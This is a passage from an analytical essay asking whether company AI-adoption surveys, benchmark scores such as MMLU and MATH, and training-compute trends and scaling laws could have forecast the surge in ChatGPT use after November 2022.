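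A forecaster on the cut-off date didn't have the 50% figure. The latest published figure was 56% for 2021, up six points, so adoption seemed to be growing again. Suppose any rise on the previous year counts as a signal that a surge will begin in the next calendar year. This gave signals in 2018, 2019 and 2021, but a surge followed only the last. It correctly gave no signal in 2020. Using Laplace's rule of succession, the hit rate is 2/3 and the false alarm rate is 3/5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and the signal is almost worthless.

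### Why growth inside companies did not show

McKinsey asked respondents whether their organization had adopted AI, yes or no. A bank counted as an adopter once its fraud team ran a single model. If 10,000 of its employees then started using a chatbot every day, the bank still counted only once. Half of respondents already answered yes in 2022, so greater use inside their companies could not raise the headline figure. The survey also did not cover students, retired people or AI use at home.

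Most of the reported uses were in operations and analytics. From a list of 39 uses, adopters most often chose optimizing service operations (24%), creating AI-based products (20%) and analyzing customer service (19%). Call center automation was chosen by 16%. None of the ten most common uses was a general assistant that an employee could ask for help with a letter or a spreadsheet.

The AI capability adopters most often reported using was robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks, at 39%. Transformers, the model design behind ChatGPT, tied for last at 11% with generative adversarial networks, an older method of making images. That 11% is about 80 people, or between 5% and 6% of everyone surveyed.

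That figure is probably too low. A third of adopters said their organizations used software that understands written text, and by 2022 much of the best software of that kind ran on transformers, which a marketing manager answering the survey had no reason to know. Another third reported virtual agents or conversational interfaces. This was a weak signal, because most such agents at the time handled a narrow range of customer questions and companies had been buying them for years.

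Some of the growth that McKinsey reported came from a change in its questionnaire. The average adopter used 3.8 capabilities in 2022, twice as many as in 2018, but McKinsey had lengthened its list from nine capabilities to fifteen over the same period. The share of the list that the average adopter used rose from about a fifth to about a quarter.

### Why official figures were so much lower

Government surveys taken before the surge found that fewer than 10% of firms used AI. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms and found that 3.2% had used AI between 2016 and 2018. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the previous year's survey and put the share below 6%. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), based on a sample of 148,000 firms, reported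 that 8% of EU firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2021 and only 1% used software that generates text or speech.

Much of the gap between 3% and 50% comes from how the surveys treat company size. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, and nearly all firms are small. The table takes the distribution of American firms and jobs from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, and adds invented rates of AI use:

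| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | AI use (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 4% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 8% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 30% |

In this example, about 4.5% of firms use AI, but those firms employ about 20% of workers. Both figures are correct and come from the same answers. Weighting by employment has the same effect in the real data. It raises the 3.2% that Acemoglu and colleagues found to 12.6%, and the other Census figure from under 6% to just over 18%.

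The wording of survey questions matters about as much. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that her team counted only AI used in production and excluded firms that just sold products relying on it. The Census Bureau kept a similar restriction in 2023, when it added a question to its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey on whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). European firms are five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as to use it in production.

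The St. Louis Fed economists attribute the puzzle mostly to question wording, while Allen thinks sampling and the unit of analysis are probably the biggest factor. The two effects are similar in size. The new wording multiplied the US figure by about 1.7. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, a factor of about 1.8.

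The wording can't explain everything, however. The St. Louis Fed economists calculated that if American firms followed the European pattern, 34% would have been using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the share the Census Bureau measured with its broader question at the end of the year. They suggest that Eurostat gets more yeses because it lists specific technologies, which reminds people of software they might not think of as AI. Survey design can also affect results within one government. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census survey designed for the purpose.

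McKinsey's sample probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, describe it as unrepresentative. People who care about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it and to work for a company that uses it.

### When the surveys registered generative AI

The headline figures in the first company surveys after ChatGPT's release barely changed. The Eurostat series comes from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

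| Survey | Last reading before ChatGPT | First reading after | A later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, organizations worldwide | 50% (mid-2022) | 55% (spring 2023) | 72% (early 2024) |
| Eurostat, EU firms with ten or more staff | 7.7% (2021) | 8.1% (2023) | 13.5% (2024) |
| US Census Bureau, all employers | 3.2% (2016–2018) | 3.7% (September 2023) | 5.4% (February 2024) |

McKinsey's 55% for overall AI adoption was within the range of the previous five years, and this headline figure did not become clearly unusual until early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. McKinsey detected the change sooner by adding a question about generative AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), 65% of respondents said their organizations regularly used generative AI, nearly double the share ten months before, which implies about a third in the spring of 2023. Most of those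 organizations must already have counted as AI adopters, so their use of chatbots added little to the total.

Something similar happened in Europe, where overall AI use among firms rose by less than half a percentage point between the 2021 and 2023 surveys. National statistical offices carried out the 2021 survey in the first months of the year, and if they kept to that calendar, the 2023 survey reached firms only weeks or months after ChatGPT's launch. Use of software that generates text or speech roughly doubled over the same period, from about 1% to 2.1%, and reached 5.4% in 2024, according to EU Reporter. This category, the only one on the form that described what ChatGPT does, changed before the total did, though a rise of about one percentage point was easy to dismiss as rounding.

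American statisticians had no current figures on business use of AI when ChatGPT came out. The Census Bureau began asking about AI in its fortnightly survey in September 2023, nearly ten months later. The survey's 3.7% adoption rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 3.2%, because the older calculation left out firms that answered "do not know". Bonney and colleagues adjusted for this and found that use had risen substantially, but they still saw no "explosion of AI use among businesses" by February 2024, when ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users.

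The Census Bureau's data for 2022 did contain a sign of acceleration. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) appears to report that 68% of AI-using firms had adopted the technology in 2021 or 2022. For cloud computing, specialized software and the other technologies in the survey, more firms had started earlier. This would have interested a forecaster in November 2022, but the article was not published until September 2025.

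The three surveys still disagree about the level of adoption. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Eurostat's figure for 2025 is 20%. Tinkoff and colleagues' McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 reports 89%, up from 88% a year earlier. That figure has almost no room left to rise, so it will be a poor guide to the next surge too. McKinsey now also asks how extensively companies use AI, and the share using it at scale across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

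### Asking people directly

ChatGPT's use showed up in polls of individuals sooner than in the headline company figures. In March 2023, less than four months after the launch, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found that 14% of adults had tried it, and by July 18% had. McKinsey's new survey question about generative AI also detected the change in spring 2023, but overall company adoption rates barely moved, partly because many early users weren't using ChatGPT for an employer. Around 40% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 now use generative AI for learning, according to the European Data Portal, and a survey of businesses would miss the students among them.

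Surveys of workers also give higher figures than surveys of firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked a national sample of Americans about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of the workforce used it for work and about 50% of the population used it outside work. Only 12% of the workforce had used it daily in the previous week, so the share who use it at all is a generous measure of adoption.

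Individuals also misjudge their own AI use. In a late-2024 survey by Gallup and Telescope, about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week but only 36% realized it, according to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*. This problem is smaller for chatbots, because people who type questions into ChatGPT usually know they are using AI. Pollsters could not ask about ChatGPT before it existed, so polls of individuals were a lagging indicator that could confirm the surge within months but not predict it.

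### Use that employers did not know about

Part of the difference between workers' and firms' answers comes from employees using AI without telling anyone, a practice often called "shadow AI". For example, an analyst might paste a report into a free chatbot to summarize it. The company has no contract or invoice for the chatbot, so the manager who fills in the survey honestly answers that the firm doesn't use AI. The Census Bureau's respondents often work in finance or accounting, and some told interviewers that they knew little about their company's technical plans. About 10% of firms still answered "do not know" in late 2025.

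Allen cites surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 which found that employees did a fair amount of their AI use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Early on, employees had reason to keep quiet because companies worried about the security of the new tools. Now there may instead be pressure to report AI use, because executives are keen to present it as a sign of efficiency.

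Unreported use was probably never the main reason for the gap. Allen doubts that it still affects the statistics much, since executives now report very high adoption. In a November 2025 survey by the Atlanta Fed, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The St. Louis Fed economists considered whether workers were hiding their use but concluded that question wording explained the gap better. Their evidence is from 2025, however, when many companies had bought licenses for their staff. Few had done so in the first months of 2023, so hidden use must have made up a larger share of the total then, although nobody measured it well enough to say how much.

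### Were the surveys meant to predict this?

Eurostat's figures inform EU policy, including the 2030 targets for the digital transformation of businesses. Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to know how automation affects jobs and wages. McKinsey, which advises executives, was looking for the practices that separate companies that profit from AI from those that don't. None of these surveys was meant to forecast consumer behavior, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing the rise of a free chatbot.

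This defense works better for the data than for McKinsey's explanation of them. In a companion article, McKinsey attributed the plateau to companies' failure to invest in the organizational change that AI required and to a shortage of skilled people, rather than to saturation. A typical project needed a data scientist, a machine-learning engineer, a product manager and a designer. This was a reasonable account of AI in 2022, and it implied that adoption would pick up slowly, as companies trained and hired. ChatGPT removed this bottleneck because companies could use it without those specialists, and adoption rose by 22 points in under two years. McKinsey's consultants did expect better language software to bring a wave of new applications, and the companion article mentions generative models, but neither appears in the adoption figures.

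The organizational argument has held up better for profits. In 2026 only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, while 80% said it had made them personally more productive. A forecaster could therefore have relied on company surveys to predict how slowly firms turn a technology into earnings, but would have gone wrong by assuming the same pace for individuals.

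These surveys are more promising as leading indicators when they ask firms about their plans. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At the beginning of 2025 about 9% said yes, and by the end of June actual use was in line with that, Allen notes. Over a longer period, however, an analysis reported by TechInformed found that adoption first fell short of expectations, then outpaced them, and matched them more closely by late 2025. Companies seem to be worse at predicting how AI will affect them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The Census question has existed only since September 2023, so nobody knows what it would have shown before the surge.

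## Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores rose quickly in 2022, while AI funding fell and the best-known survey of company adoption was about to show a plateau. Of the widely followed indicators, benchmarks gave the clearest evidence that language models were improving. They were much weaker evidence that the public would want to use those models, because the main tests were exams, and doing well in an exam is only a small part of being useful in conversation.

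### Two exams

Forecasters at the time followed two tests in particular. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online material, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

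One high-school mathematics question in MMLU is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the choices. The answer is 76, not the tempting 75, because the list includes both ends. A law question is whether a salesman can claim damages after he drives past a no-trespassing sign and sets off an explosive charge that the owner buried in the driveway. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5% of MMLU right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by guesswork, that specialists in each subject would get 89.8%.

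The second test, MATH, came from an overlapping group six months later. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, Tom has three identical yellow marbles and one each of red, green and blue, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. The answer is 7, one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colors. Models must produce their own answers, which a program compares with the correct ones, so guessing is nearly useless. Six university students had an hour to try twenty of the problems. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

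### The scores

The table gives the scores that later accounts usually cite, with the date on which each became public.

| Date | Model and maker | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 43.9% | |
| March 2021 | GPT-2 with extra mathematics training, OpenAI | | 6.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 60.0% | |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla, DeepMind | 67.6% | |
| June 2022 | Minerva, Google | | 50.3% |
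| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM, Google | 75.2% | |
| **30 November 2022** | **Release of ChatGPT** | | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 86.4% | |

In the first MMLU paper, GPT-3 scored below UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, which got 48.9%. GPT-3's result attracted more attention because three smaller versions had all scored around 25%, no better than guessing, and only the largest did better. The DeepMind scores come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which notes that Chinchilla had already passed what forecasters expected for June 2023. The Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

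The GPT-2 model that set the first record on the MATH benchmark had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored only 5.2%, though it did not get the extra mathematics training that GPT-2 did.

### Extending the trend

On the cut-off date a forecaster could have extended the MMLU scores with a ruler. They rose by 31.3 points in the 25 months from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM, or about 1.25 points a month. Five more months at that rate gives a forecast for March 2023:

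75.2 + (5 × 1.25) ≈ 81%

GPT-4 scored 86.4% that month, about five points above the line's forecast. Starting the line from UnifiedQA lowers the forecast by another point. An error of five or six points is a good result for such a simple method.

The trend in MATH scores is harder to extrapolate. Until the end of June 2022, the published record was 6.9%, unchanged for over a year, and the best available theory predicted that it would stay low. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested GPT-2 at four sizes and found that a model about fifteen times larger scored only 1.5 points higher. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes their original wording, that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size". If that trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3. They concluded that progress on MATH would need better algorithms, not just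 bigger models.

Google's Minerva reached 50.3% fifteen months later. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built it from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and their results separate the causes of the jump:

| Step | MATH score |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| The same model after further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages | 33.6% |
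| The same, answering each problem 64 times and submitting the most common answer | 50.3% |

The last step works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so the wrong answers scatter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 14.1%, more than the full-sized PaLM. The remark about scale was therefore correct as far as anyone had tested it, since PaLM was 360 times the size of the GPT-2 model that set the first record and beat it by less than two points. The trend line failed because it was fitted to model size and couldn't account for the better methods that researchers found within fifteen months.

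The jump does not seem to have come from memorized answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took twenty problems that a mid-sized Minerva model had solved, reworded them or changed their numbers, and found no clear drop in accuracy.

After June 2022, the MATH record consisted of two scores 43 percentage points apart. A straight line through them passes 100% before the end of 2023. A careful forecaster would have predicted only that the next score would be higher than 50%.

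MMLU and MATH scores are percentages of exam questions answered correctly, and there was no known way to convert them into a number of users. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 70.0% on MMLU, five points below Flan-PaLM, which Google had described in October 2022. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the tenth percentile of human candidates. If exam results had driven public interest, the surge should have begun with Flan-PaLM.

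### Similar models, few users

Software developers had been able to use models close to ChatGPT's for most of 2022. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, which let developers' programs send text to a model and receive a reply. Anyone who opened an account could also try the models on a web page called the Playground.

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, tuned to follow instructions, the default for API customers. It added text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, in March and its successor, text-davinci-003, on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out. Few outsiders knew that a new generation had arrived, because OpenAI did not publicly use the name GPT-3.5 until around ChatGPT's launch. A week after the launch, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update. In June, Lewkowycz and colleagues had tested "davinci-002" as OpenAI's latest public model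 and recorded 19.1% on MATH, almost three times the published record before Minerva. Any developer could pay to use that model.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from earlier models' scores. He thought it was just easier to access and use. His colleague Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

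Popular Science counted more than 300 tools based on GPT-3, most of them for businesses. Jasper's marketing software was among the successes, but none of the tools became a mass-market chatbot. This is fairly strong evidence that capability alone was not enough for mass adoption. However, OpenAI long restricted open-ended chatbots built on its models, so some of the missing demand may have been for products that developers were not allowed to launch.

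### What human feedback changed

GPT-3 was trained to continue a text, so it often treated a request as the start of a document. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more story ideas of the same kind, while InstructGPT wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

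Forty contractors wrote sample replies and ranked the model's own. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer, and then adjusted the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI later used the same method for ChatGPT. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage of tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

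Labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Part of that gap came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting, since InstructGPT's share fell to 71% when the researchers first gave GPT-3 a few worked examples. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had not supplied any of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. However, the labelers were a small group working mostly in English.

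Tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, however, lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the tuning. Someone who compared the two models on those tests alone would have concluded that InstructGPT was slightly worse.

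Most public tests covered classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of the prompts from API users. Around 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. To check whether this mismatch mattered, OpenAI tuned a copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, a large collection of public test tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that copy 78% of the time.

GPT-4 showed the same split between exam ability and usefulness. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after tuning on human feedback, so its exam ability came from earlier training.

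Tuning can't fully explain the surge, though, because API customers had the tuned models for ten months before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web page that needed no technical knowledge, and remembered what the user had just asked, so a person could say "make it shorter" and get a shorter version. OpenAI also trained it on conversations, and one of its builders told MIT Technology Review that this data had a big positive effect. Nobody has measured these effects separately. The price and the simple web page probably mattered most to people who had never heard of an API, while the conversational training gave them a reason to come back.

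### Nobody scored the conversation

None of the widely used benchmarks of 2022 measured whether a conversation was pleasant or helpful. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose not to measure this in MMLU. They considered testing the text that models write, but researchers had no agreed way to grade it, and multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Companies asked people to rate their own chatbots, as Google did with LaMDA, but these in-house scores could not be used to compare models from different companies.

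The first detailed account of the gap between benchmark scores and user preferences came half a year after ChatGPT. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) noted that MMLU and HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford, could not reliably distinguish a chat-tuned model from the raw model underneath it, although users strongly preferred the tuned one. The paper compared answers to an MMLU question about central banks from LLaMA, a raw model from Meta, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that the same team had tuned on conversations. Both models answered correctly that the money supply rises when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated its first answer three times with small variations, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and jobs. The two models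 would have received the same MMLU score for this exchange, since MMLU doesn't include follow-up questions.

Preference judgments can also miss factual errors, as the same example shows. Vicuna wrote that bond purchases might push interest rates up, when they normally push them down. GPT-4, which the researchers used as an automatic judge, called the answer accurate.

Their other proposal was Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types any prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. The site then reveals the models' names. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month and more than 3 million by the spring of 2025. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

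The site turns votes into ratings with a method from chess. In its usual form, the probability that people prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins in eleven. The formula can also convert win rates into rating leads, which puts older results on the same scale. The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. OpenAI's own raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, a lead of about 150 points. On this rough measure, the change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, which left exam scores flat or slightly lower, produced twice the gain in user preference of the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which raised MMLU by 16 points. The factor of two is only a rough guide, because the two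 comparisons used different prompts and raters, and GPT-3 was easy to beat because it so often failed to follow instructions.

A site like Chatbot Arena would have been a better indicator in 2022 than MMLU, but still an incomplete one, because its ratings compare models with each other and don't measure how many people want to use them. People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes on models that stayed fixed and finds that users have become harder to please. The closest thing to an Arena result before the cut-off was Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, which came out in March 2022, more than eight months before the launch. Few people outside the field treated it as news about consumer products.

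### How much of a warning was it?

Defenders of benchmarks as a leading indicator can point to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, when the score on a test that its designers had expected to resist bigger models rose from 7% to 50% in one step. Forecasters had predicted a score only about a quarter as high. Planned Obsolescence treats the 2022 scores as one of several signs that experts had badly underestimated language models. Unlike the October funding rounds, the jump was large, numerical and easy to find. It correctly indicated the direction of the technology, and anyone who took it seriously would have been less surprised by GPT-4.

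But Minerva's jump came from mathematics training and answering each problem 64 times, neither of which had much to do with ChatGPT. The public never used Minerva. General surveys did not show an unusual year either. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index reported that improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal", partly because models were already close to the top of the older tests.

Those older tests also gave false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. Researchers introduced the harder SuperGLUE in 2019 to replace it, and models had essentially matched people on that by 2020. A simple rule would predict a surge within twelve months in any year when models reach the human range on a recent language benchmark. It would have given signals in 2019, 2020 and 2022, but not 2021, and a surge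 followed only the 2022 signal. With Laplace's correction, the hit rate is 2/3 and the false alarm rate is 3/5, for a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the same as for McKinsey's adoption figures. Four years of data can't support much precision, and "the human range" is loose enough to allow other counts, but it is hard to find a reasonable version of the rule that does well.

Benchmarks do better if the question is only about capability. The hypothetical forecaster who put the chance of a surge in any given quarter at 2.4% was already 80% sure that models would become good enough. If the 2022 scores had made the forecaster certain of that, the estimate would have risen to only 3%. Exam scores could not reduce the remaining uncertainty, which was about uptake and timing.

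Benchmark scores also did not track usage in the months after ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023, GPT-4 brought the largest rise in MMLU scores since the test began, but traffic to ChatGPT's website fell in June. OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, so most visitors never saw the improvement.

### Worn-out tests

MMLU and MATH are now nearly useless for tracking progress. GPT-4 scored within four points of the estimated specialist score on MMLU in March 2023, and later models have exceeded that estimate. Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examines. Leading models also solve nearly all of MATH, where a score of 40% once seemed to require an impossibly large model.

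Researchers have responded with harder benchmarks. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. When it appeared in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of them and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

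## Training compute

Training compute also kept growing through 2022. It had a better theory behind it than any other indicator, because researchers had measured how much language models improve with more training compute. Forecasters who followed it had good reason to expect better models, but it gave them no basis for predicting that tens of millions of people would start using one that winter.

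### Estimating it from the outside

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so other people have to work it out. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) sets out two methods. One counts the operations that a model performs on each training example and multiplies by the number of examples. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, and assumes that the chips do useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that set off the boom in neural networks, the sums are:

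Counting operations: 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷

Timing the chips: 2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers calculating the model's answer and then working out how to correct the model, which takes about twice as much work as the first step. The two results rarely agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

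Language models allow a shortcut. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost at about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Researchers usually quote this as about 3,640 petaflop-days, where a petaflop-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

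These figures cover only the final training run, not experiments or failed attempts, and they depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, so the series lacked the figure that would have mattered most in November 2022.

### Three growth rates

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

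Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), several times as many as OpenAI had used. They argued that OpenAI had mixed two trends. Training compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015 a few rich companies began training far larger models, whose compute then doubled more slowly, about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to a small sample that ended as these larger models appeared, so its growth estimate was bound to be steep.

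The doubling time matters a great deal over a forecaster's usual horizon. Over two years, compute grows by a factor of 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months):

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 2 times |
| Largest models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 5 times |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 18 times |
| OpenAI's estimate, from 2012 | 3.4 months | 133 times |

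A two-year compute forecast based on OpenAI's number would therefore have been about 25 times higher than one based on the trend for the largest models. The slower trend is uncertain, since it rests on 16 models and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues also picked out the large models by eye before fitting a statistical threshold to their choice, and said they were not confident in the division.

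The data end in February 2022, but PaLM, which Google announced that April, allows a later check before the cut-off date. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The shortcut gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3 used 23 months earlier. That increase is somewhat above the central estimate for the largest models but within the interval. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, training compute was still growing at roughly the same rate as it had for years.

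### Scaling laws

A language model in training guesses the next token over and over, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model of the best size for its budget, with plenty of text to learn from, the relation was:

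loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ compute in petaflop-days)^0.05

At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.76. With a hundred times as much compute, it gives 1.40, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 17% to about 25%. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

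The formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could estimate a large model's loss from small, cheap ones before paying to train it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in bigger models, and expected more companies to build and deploy them as a result.

But users don't care about loss. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that particular abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the full model 80%. A forecaster could predict from the loss that the next model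 would be better at language in general, but not whether people would enjoy talking to it.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. For two years, most developers kept training on about 300 billion tokens and used their extra compute to make models larger.

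In March 2022 DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed that this was a mistake. Based on more than 400 trained models, it concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. The disagreement came partly from the schedule for shrinking a model's learning steps during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. When they took results from partway through a run, the steps had not yet fully shrunk, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

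The DeepMind team fitted a new formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

No model can remove the 1.69, since text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for a small model and the last is the penalty for too little text. The team tested the idea by building Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher:

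| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Avoidable loss | 0.303 | 0.247 |

By the formula, Chinchilla's avoidable loss was 19% lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other teams have since confirmed the equal-growth rule, although one team found that a model needs less text per parameter when the text is higher quality.

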